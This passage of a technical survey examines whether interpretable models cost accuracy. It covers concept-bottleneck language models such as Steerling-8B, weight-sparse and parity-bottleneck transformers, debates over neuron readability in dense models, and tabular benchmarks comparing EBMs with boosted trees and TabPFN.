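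The appendix gives two values for the last size exponent, 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table. The exponent for ordinary diffusion models lies between them, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the penalty does not grow with scale. However, a shift in an exponent makes the percentage penalty change with scale. If the percentage were fixed, the loss exponents in each pair would be equal, but in both pairs their intervals do not overlap. Taken literally, the fits imply that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss relative to the ordinary model's by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models, so the concept models would eventually have the lower loss.

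Madsen and colleagues do not make that claim, and they offer a more likely explanation. The library has the same number of concepts at every model size. In the smallest model, the concept module accounts for 89% of the parameters and, by their formula, about two thirds of the compute, compared with 4% of the parameters at 8B. The smallest concept models therefore perform unusually badly, and the curve looks steeper because this disadvantage shrinks as the models grow. The shrinking disadvantage would also make it hard to see a performance penalty that grows slowly with scale.

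The estimates of irreducible loss do not show whether concept models do better or worse in the long run, because the intervals overlap. The estimates are about 0.7 lower for the concept models in both pairs, which is implausible for a module that adds no information about the next token. For diffusion models, the ends of the intervals allow anything from a long-run penalty of about 0.5 to an advantage of 2.7.

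The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" that the paper describes. The budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models, and the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and it has no counterpart without the concept module.

The researchers used the small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 12% higher than predicted. A simple power law would have predicted 2.25. The forecast of 2.61 was reasonable for a model so much larger than those it was based on, especially as Steerling-8B had a different mix of training data. This result shows that the loss of a concept model is fairly predictable, but it doesn't measure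 how much lower the loss would have been without concepts.

All four of the study's interpretability measures also improved with compute in both families. At 8B, concept contribution was 0.876, somewhat below the 0.915 predicted from the trend. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions then raised the contribution to 0.893 but increased the statistical dependence between the known and unknown parts from 1.55 to 2.86, so the two overlapped more.

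### Comparison with other language models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. According to Madsen and colleagues, those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but far lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After instruction tuning, the relative gap was wider, at 26%: Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

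The models in these comparisons differ in training data and compute as well as in the concept layer, and most of the models compared with Steerling-8B are autoregressive. Madsen and colleagues also report problems with Steerling-8B that were unrelated to interpretability. Its first training run masked too much of the text in the later stages, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a better recipe raised its MMLU score by 17 points and a mathematics score by 30.

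With so many differences, the concept layer could account for most of the gap or for none of it. Madsen and colleagues infer from the benchmarks that interpretability "does not come at the cost of capability". Testing this inference would require training a second 8B diffusion model with the same data, compute and training schedule but no concept module, and a third with the module but no residual. The second model would show how much capability a language model loses when concept labels are added, and the third how much it loses when it has to depend on them.

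## Sparse transformers

A concept layer labels the variables near a network's output, but the computation that produces them stays opaque. Sparse transformers restrict that computation, either by removing most of the network's connections or by allowing only a few features to be active at a time.

### Why a dense model is hard to read

For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from the lists of earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's list separately, using units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the list, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by another set of weights, and adds it to the list.

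In an ordinary, dense model, almost every weight is nonzero. If the layers pass along a list of 2,048 numbers, each neuron has 2,048 incoming weights and 2,048 outgoing ones. Each input is also a sum of contributions from all the earlier layers, so tracing one neuron's behaviour soon involves the whole network.

Many neurons also respond to things that look unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two numbers have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions 120 degrees apart also fit. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, measuring along the directions of A, B and C gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero recovers the right answer. If A and B are active together, both measure 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore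 works as long as features rarely occur together, but the first of the two numbers responds to all three features.

Finding the features would not be enough to make the model readable, because their connections overlap too. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, all features write to and read from the same limited stream. Two features that never interact in practice can therefore have a large weight between them, which researchers call an interference weight. A reader can easily mistake it for part of the mechanism.

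### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit during training until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. In a matrix that connects 4,000 residual stream channels to 16,000 neurons, this would leave 64,000 of 64 million weights, or an average of four inputs per neuron. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a connection can return later if its update is large enough.

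Under such a limit, spreading one concept over ten neurons uses up ten sets of connections, so training tends to put it in one place. The method also rules out most interference weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same team, calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to guarantee that these weights are ruled out, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

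### Counting the edges of a circuit

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size on 20 Python tasks, each of which requires the model to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Guessing between the two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. The algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node and minimises the task loss and the circuit's size together. Since a switch has no useful gradient, the algorithm uses a smooth substitute, much as SYMPOL does for hard tree splits. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation from the training data, so it carries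 no information about the current text.

The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges. The final score is a geometric mean, so one very large circuit raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges score 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

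The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely. These two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a person could probably find this mechanism by inspecting the weights.

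Another circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the model should fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model did fail on them. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence of understanding than the edge count, because the circuit was used to predict an error that nobody had seen before.

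The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked them out by hand, which took about a day of work each. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

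Changing the number of nonzero weights trades circuit size against pretraining loss, while widening the network moves the whole frontier between them. Spreading one million weights over 40,000 neurons instead of 10,000 reduces the average number of connections per neuron from 100 to 25. The wider network is also more expressive, because training can place the same number of weights in many more positions. However, Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

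The comparison at equal loss also leaves out the compute needed to reach that loss. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered among them. Many neurons also stop responding during training. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the compute required, but they doubt that networks with scattered zeros will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

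### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three English tasks. On two of them, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task for which the network had no circuit. The real task was to complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Switching off the rest of the network can evidently create a mechanism that the network never used.

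The circuits for real tasks had related faults. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name, but in the pruned circuit it gave all tokens equal attention and worked only because the remaining nodes responded only to names. In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the second rule, which always fails when the genders match.

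Drori set inactive nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. The criticism therefore applies most directly to Drori's version of the method. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, but a node could pass that check and still play a different role in the pruned circuit.

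As Drori notes, none of this is evidence against sparse training itself. But it makes circuit size a risky target, because a more misleading circuit can get a better pruning score. A reply to Drori's post suggests switching off the excluded nodes in random or deliberately difficult combinations, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the other nodes do.

### Reading one weight at a time

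Testing weights individually avoids having to choose a task or prune the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

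To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight active only where the rule holds, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also computed recovery for the opposite rule, which keeps the weight active only where $f$ does not hold. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.0008, recovery for the opposite rule is 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 for the rule and at most 0.25 for its opposite, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The weight in this example meets both recovery thresholds.

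| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of readable weights is over six times as large in the sparse story model as in the other, but it is still under 10%, below the 12 to 31% range in the paper's abstract. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

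Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation across far more weights. Removing one weight therefore changes the loss very little, and noise can determine whether a rule passes. This makes the dense model harder for a person to understand, but it does not prove that its weights have no describable function.

The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of them refer to a single token or its neighbours. In the Python model, one neuron responded to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate rules for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A weight that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation would fail the test even if its function were clear.

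### Limiting active features instead

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) presents the ParityTransformer, which keeps its weights dense but limits how many features can be active. A bottleneck before every MLP layer represents the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds it from those features alone. The MLP layer receives only the rebuilt version, so it gets no information from outside the active features. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, the output layer also receives an unexplained remainder.

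A dictionary of this size normally takes a lot of memory and time, because the processor has to store and load a direction for every feature. Learned dictionaries would increase a model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion and make each training token take about three times as long. Mack and colleagues calculate the directions instead. They write a feature's number in binary, and each coordinate of its direction depends on a fixed subset of the digits. The coordinate is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if the number is odd. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive, because both are ones, and a coordinate that uses only the first digit is negative. With 2,048 coordinates, this rule can produce about four million directions. No two overlap by more than 0.045, on a scale where identical directions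 score 1.

The directions have no meaning at first and must become useful through training. The bottleneck searches level by level, scoring only features linked to the best ones on the level above, which avoids comparing the residual stream with every direction.

The researchers trained these models on 20 billion tokens and then trained dense models of the same shape until they reached nearly the same loss:

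| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.808 |
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 2.828 |
| ParityTransformer | 0.2 billion | 20 billion | 3.158 |
| Dense | 0.2 billion | 2.13 billion | 3.135 |

The larger ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens as its dense counterpart, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. The smaller one took about 14 times as long as its dense counterpart. Mack and colleagues estimate a factor of 8 to 14 at 1.3 billion parameters, far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight sparsity.

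This multiple is probably too low because of the dense baseline. It was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

Mack and colleagues compared the readability of the ParityTransformer's features with that of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a trained dense model's activations as a short list of features. The ParityTransformer did better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a given concept. It also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. On three known circuits, the researchers had to edit fewer features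 to change the model's answer. But the ParityTransformer did worse on automated interpretation, which measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when that feature is active.

These scores are weak evidence in either direction. Mack and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretation, probing and editing. The ParityTransformer's smaller performance penalty also does not show that it offers a better trade-off than weight sparsity, because there is no circuit size for it. Its bottlenecks make the inputs to each MLP layer easier to read, but the weights inside the layer are still dense, and attention is unrestricted.

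### Extra compute or higher loss

A model that needs 8 times the compute to match a dense model's loss will have a higher loss when both use the same compute. On a graph of loss against compute, the difference in compute is the horizontal distance between the two models' curves, and the difference in loss is the vertical distance.

If the sparse model always needs $k$ times the compute, its loss with compute $C$ equals the dense model's loss with $C/k$. Language-model loss falls slowly with compute. For ordinary autoregressive models, Madsen and colleagues found it roughly proportional to $C^{-0.06}$, and with that exponent the sparse model's loss is $k^{0.06}$ times the dense model's. For a dense model with a loss of 2.50, this gives:

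| Compute needed for equal loss | Sparse model's loss with equal compute |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.83 |
| 14 times | 2.93 |
| 100 times | 3.30 |
| 1,000 times | 3.78 |

The figures are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from other models and the multiple can change with scale. In the ParityTransformers table, for example, the multiple was lower for the larger pair. Training a dense model on all 20 billion tokens would measure the vertical gap directly.

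The same model's loss in accuracy can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Mack and colleagues say their bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling in capabilities", since their models match the dense ones on standard benchmarks, but in that comparison the ParityTransformer is trained on several times as much text. A developer with spare compute can offset the loss in accuracy by training for longer, but one who already uses all the compute or text available has to accept a higher loss in exchange for transparency.

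### Readable neurons in dense models

The benefit of sparsity depends on how unreadable dense models are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers have greatly underestimated how interpretable the neurons in dense models are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

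The new estimate, for Qwen3-32B, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look mixed began with a single function that then expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account, superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons, which were in an image model whose design made its last layers hard to interpret.

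Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

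In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided better-controlled evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

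*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested another Qwen model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some had mixed roles.

A small percentage of neurons can still be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could not read that many neurons for each token, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

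These findings weaken the case for using sparsity to get readable neurons, since dense models may already have them. They are less relevant to the connections between neurons, which weight sparsity limits. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact usually represent related concepts, but that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get the fact wrong. Sparse training produced circuits with a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models, and in the study of single weights, almost none of the dense models' connections had a reliable description. However, the dense models in both comparisons were small, and part of Cammarata's argument is that newer and better-designed networks are easier to read.

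In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose extracting circuits from existing dense models, which would avoid sparse training. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for "double quotation mark" to "single" and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model still makes the predictions and the sparse one is only used to explain them, so the explanation can again be wrong about the dense model.

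## The cost measured on tabular benchmarks

Training a large language model costs so much that researchers can rarely afford to train two matched models, one interpretable and one opaque. Models for tabular data often train in seconds or minutes, so researchers can compare many of them on dozens of datasets. Rudin and colleagues hold that most algorithms predict about equally well on such data, as the Rashomon-set argument would suggest. Large benchmarks support this for many datasets, but not all.

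The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the most accurate readable model in several of these comparisons. It is an additive model that builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees, so the curves rise and fall in steps. It can also add functions of two features, which people can read as heat maps.

### Seven additive models against seven common ones

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven widely used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned the models by cross-validation in 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model per dataset, and found "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, their results put two additive models, the EBM and IGANN, on the frontier. IGANN is a neural network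 whose curves start as straight lines and bend only where the data require it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also questions their interpretability criteria, which rated decision trees low.

A strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate, so a few counterexamples are enough to refute it. The verdict leaves open how much accuracy a readable model loses on a particular dataset. An earlier study by largely the same team, Zschech and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Interpretable ML Models*, reached the same verdict with 12 datasets, five additive models and four opaque ones. On its five regression tasks, the EBM had the lowest error of all the readable models. The table gives RMSE, and the last column compares the EBM with the best opaque model:

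| Dataset | Linear regression | Additive splines | EBM | Best opaque model | EBM's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.093 | −11% |
| Violent crime | 0.312 | 0.503 | 0.311 | 0.319 | −3% |
| Student grades | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.712 | +3% |
| House prices | 0.352 | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.163 | +11% |
| Bike rentals | 0.499 | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.041 | +46% |

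On the first four datasets, the percentages average almost zero. On bike rentals, the EBM's error is nearly 50% higher than XGBoost's. Zschech and colleagues call the differences "marginally small" because none exceeds 0.019 in RMSE. But the absolute difference is almost the same for student grades (0.018), where it is a small part of the error, as for bike rentals (0.019), where it is a large part.

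Zschech and colleagues allowed the EBM ten two-feature functions, so it was not strictly additive. For the house-price data, which has eight features, a reader would have to study ten heat maps as well as eight curves. The splines, which use only single-feature curves, had over four times XGBoost's error on bike rentals. Their curves are also smoother than an EBM's, so the lack of two-feature functions may not explain the whole difference. On the first three datasets, plain linear regression did about as well as the EBM, so neither curves nor two-feature functions were necessary.

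Additive models are probably poorly suited to bike rental data because the number of riders at eight in the morning depends on both the weather and whether it is a working day. This is an interaction of three features, which ten pairs of features cannot fully represent. Obster studied bicycle traffic in four cities and found a significant negative correlation between model interpretability and accuracy, which contradicts the "no trade-off" verdict.

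Zschech and colleagues report the F1 score for the seven classification tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. The best additive model was never more than 0.012 behind the best opaque one. On airline satisfaction, the best additive model was ExNN, which scored 0.951 against XGBoost's 0.963. But each ExNN curve takes a weighted mix of features as its input, and Zschech and colleagues describe the result as hardly interpretable when many features are involved. The EBM scored 0.945 on the same task, 0.018 behind XGBoost.

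### Readable models compared with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest comparison of interpretable models, compares nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 binary classification datasets. It gives each method up to 50 tuning trials per setting and keeps the models small, for example by limiting decision trees to a depth of 6.

In regression, the EBM ranked significantly above every other method. Symbolic regression, IGANN and a polynomial regression with a penalty that removes terms came next. The raw scores of the EBM and symbolic regression did not differ significantly, so the EBM often won by only a little. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly the worst, but the scores of the other five methods overlapped too much to rank them.

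GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree, was unusually sensitive to class imbalance, probably because it penalizes each leaf. With that penalty, the best tree may be a single leaf that never flags a positive case, as on the credit-card fraud data, which gives an F1 score of zero. GOSDT's trees were smaller and slightly less accurate than ordinary decision trees. Van der Linden and colleagues found an advantage for optimal trees, but they compared trees under equal size limits, so the two results do not conflict.

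GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree. IGANN was the slowest method in classification. In regression, only symbolic regression took longer, because it was set to search until the 300-second time limit.

The researchers then tested whether a dataset's properties predict how well readable models do on it. They trained a random forest to predict the methods' average score from measures such as the number of rows, how closely the data follow a straight-line relationship and how similar neighbouring cases' answers are. The forest explained 64% of the variation between regression datasets but only 28% between classification datasets. In regression, the most useful measures were the similarity of neighbours' answers, the strongest correlation between any one feature and the answer, and linearity. The numbers of rows and features mattered much less. The forest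 could also predict the score difference between most pairs of regression methods, but between few pairs of classification methods.

These results do not measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models, because the comparison included no opaque model. The nine methods would have ranked the same even if XGBoost had beaten them all by 20% on every regression dataset. A dataset on which interpretable models score badly may be hard for every model.

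### Published comparisons with neural networks

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. The papers reported that the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model was better on 19%, and the two were equivalent on 9%. They reported no clear result on the rest.

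Because such verdicts depend on each author's judgement, Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores. For each dataset, they took the logarithm of the additive model's error divided by the network's error, so zero means equal error and a positive value favours the network. They found no consistent advantage for either model. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, but this advantage shrank over time and was no longer significant in recent studies.

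The lack of a significant difference here is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate. For the review's reference case, a small dataset in 2011, the estimated log-ratio of the additive model's RMSE to the network's is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.28. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore ranges from about 36% less error for the additive model than for the network to about 93% more.

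The networks were also weak baselines by current standards. Of those with a reported number of hidden layers, 70% had only one. The median network had 21 parameters, among those described in enough detail to count them. The datasets were small as well, with a median of 1,400 rows and seven features. The search ended in November 2024, so the review largely predates the newest opaque models.

After accounting for the recorded properties of the data and the networks, Doohan and colleagues found that differences between papers made up 76% of the remaining variation in the RMSE comparisons and 97% in the AUROC comparisons. This is partly because datasets within one paper are often similar. The rest may come from choices that most papers do not report, such as how carefully researchers tuned each model.

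### Tuning and the TabArena leaderboard

TabArena is a public leaderboard for tabular models that includes the EBM alongside strong opaque competitors. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, very small size or data that did not come from a real prediction task. They tested most models with default settings and with 200 random configurations, and also tested ensembles, which are weighted averages of the predictions from several configurations.

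The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise how often each model beats the others. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected win on 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. LightGBM in the table is a boosted tree ensemble, and RealMLP is a neural network:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
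| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are nearly level. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads by 240 points and should win on about 80% of datasets. Running every model at its defaults therefore treats the two equally but hides most of the gap. Tuning only the EBM would put it 30 points ahead of LightGBM. The EBM beats the random forest at every stage, so the conclusion also depends on which opaque model the EBM is compared with.

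Poor settings can also make readable models look worse than they are. In the 2022 study by Zschech and colleagues, which left most models at their defaults, the neural additive model had an RMSE of 1.214 on bike rentals, about 20 times the EBM's. The researchers attribute its poor results to unsuitable defaults. If it had been the only additive model tested, additivity would have appeared to cause a very large loss of accuracy. Similarly, an earlier paper by IGANN's developers found that IGANN could outperform the EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which found the reverse, notes that the earlier paper had set the EBM's number of interactions to zero.

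TabArena's developers reduced this risk by taking the EBM's range of settings from the EBM's developers. In a small share of runs, they failed to enforce the one-hour training limit for the EBM, which helped it slightly. Their EBM entries are harder to read than a single EBM because each entry averages at least the eight models from cross-validation. In regression, this average is still additive, but it includes every feature pair that any of its members uses. In classification, averaging probabilities generally breaks the additive form.

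Elo ratings reflect how often a model beats others but not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also report the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. With default settings, this figure is 16.0% for the EBM and 13.3% for LightGBM, although their Elo ratings are almost equal. The EBM is close to the best model on some datasets and far behind on others, while LightGBM's results are more even. After tuning and ensembling, the figure falls to 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM.

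Any such average also depends on the mix of tasks. TabArena has 38 classification datasets and only 13 regression datasets (*Position*, 2026). A benchmark with more regression tasks might show a larger gap.

### Foundation models on small datasets

Additive models have a reputation for holding up well on small datasets, where flexible models overfit. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN now compete on those datasets. TabPFN is a large neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes a new training table as part of its input and predicts the missing target values without fitting a new model. *OmniTabBench* (2026) ran TabPFN on 1,815 datasets and gives the model's intended range as up to 10,000 rows and 500 features.

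On the 33 TabArena datasets within its limits, Erickson and colleagues found that the second version, TabPFNv2, outperformed the other models by a large margin. Some of TabArena's authors also developed TabPFNv2. The following results are for tuned and ensembled models, and a dash marks datasets that are too large for TabPFNv2 or have too many features:

| Dataset | Rows | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 |
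|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 5,000 | AUROC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | AUROC | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | AUROC | 0.763 | 0.766 | – |
| Airline satisfaction | 129,880 | AUROC | 0.986 | 0.995 | – |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | RMSE | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | RMSE | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Molecular activity | 5,742 | RMSE | 0.853 | 0.756 | – |
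| Diamond prices | 53,940 | RMSE | 612 | 519 | – |

TabPFNv2 has widened the accuracy gap mainly where one already existed. For airfoil noise, the EBM's error was already 33% higher than LightGBM's, and it is 80% higher than TabPFNv2's. For concrete strength, the gap grew from 4% to 6%. TabPFNv2 did no better than the EBM on customer churn. On two other small classification datasets, about insurance policies and a marketing campaign, its AUROC was higher than the EBM's by 0.012 and 0.013, no more than the reported spread between test splits.

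These figures come from the first version of the leaderboard, in 2025. Developers can submit new models at any time, so the best opaque score on these datasets can only stay the same or improve. A readable model that matched the best opaque one in 2022 may no longer do so.

### Data on which readable models lose most

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the weakness of additive models to datasets dominated by high-order interactions (those involving several features at once). The airfoil data are probably an example. Linear regression has an RMSE of 4.74 on them, so the EBM's curves and any pairwise terms it uses remove most of the linear model's error, but TabPFNv2 removes almost half of what remains. The dataset has only 1,503 rows, so the loss of accuracy is not always small when the sample is.

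Most of the large losses in accuracy occur where the features nearly determine the answer. On airline satisfaction, the EBM has an AUROC of 0.986 and LightGBM has 0.995, which means the EBM ranks a satisfied and a dissatisfied passenger in the wrong order in about 1.4% of pairs, almost three times as often as LightGBM. Whether a bank's customer accepts an offer is much harder to predict, and the two models perform almost equally well on that task. This fits the argument that noisy data favour simple models, although noise also makes the scores of any two models more similar.

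The EBM can still nearly match LightGBM on highly predictable data. On a dataset for detecting malicious Android apps, the EBM reached an AUROC of 0.985 and LightGBM 0.986. Datasets with many features can also show a loss of accuracy. On the molecular data, which have over 1,000 features, the EBM's error was 13% higher than LightGBM's.

The size of a table alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the EBM loses relative to LightGBM. The bank-marketing and diamond datasets both have around 50,000 rows and fewer than 15 features, but the EBM almost matches LightGBM on bank-marketing and has 18% more error on diamond.

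## Whether more transparent models help people

Transparency measures such as the number of leaves or the degree of additivity are useful only if they predict what people can do with a model. For example, a doctor with the three-leaf tree for hospital stays might be able to work out its prediction in advance, notice when the prediction is wrong, or estimate the stay better with the tree than without it.

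A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The doctor can easily see that the tree predicts 8 days for a 74-year-old with three earlier admissions. But if that patient has come in for an overnight test, the doctor also has to notice that the tree does not use the reason for admission.

### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

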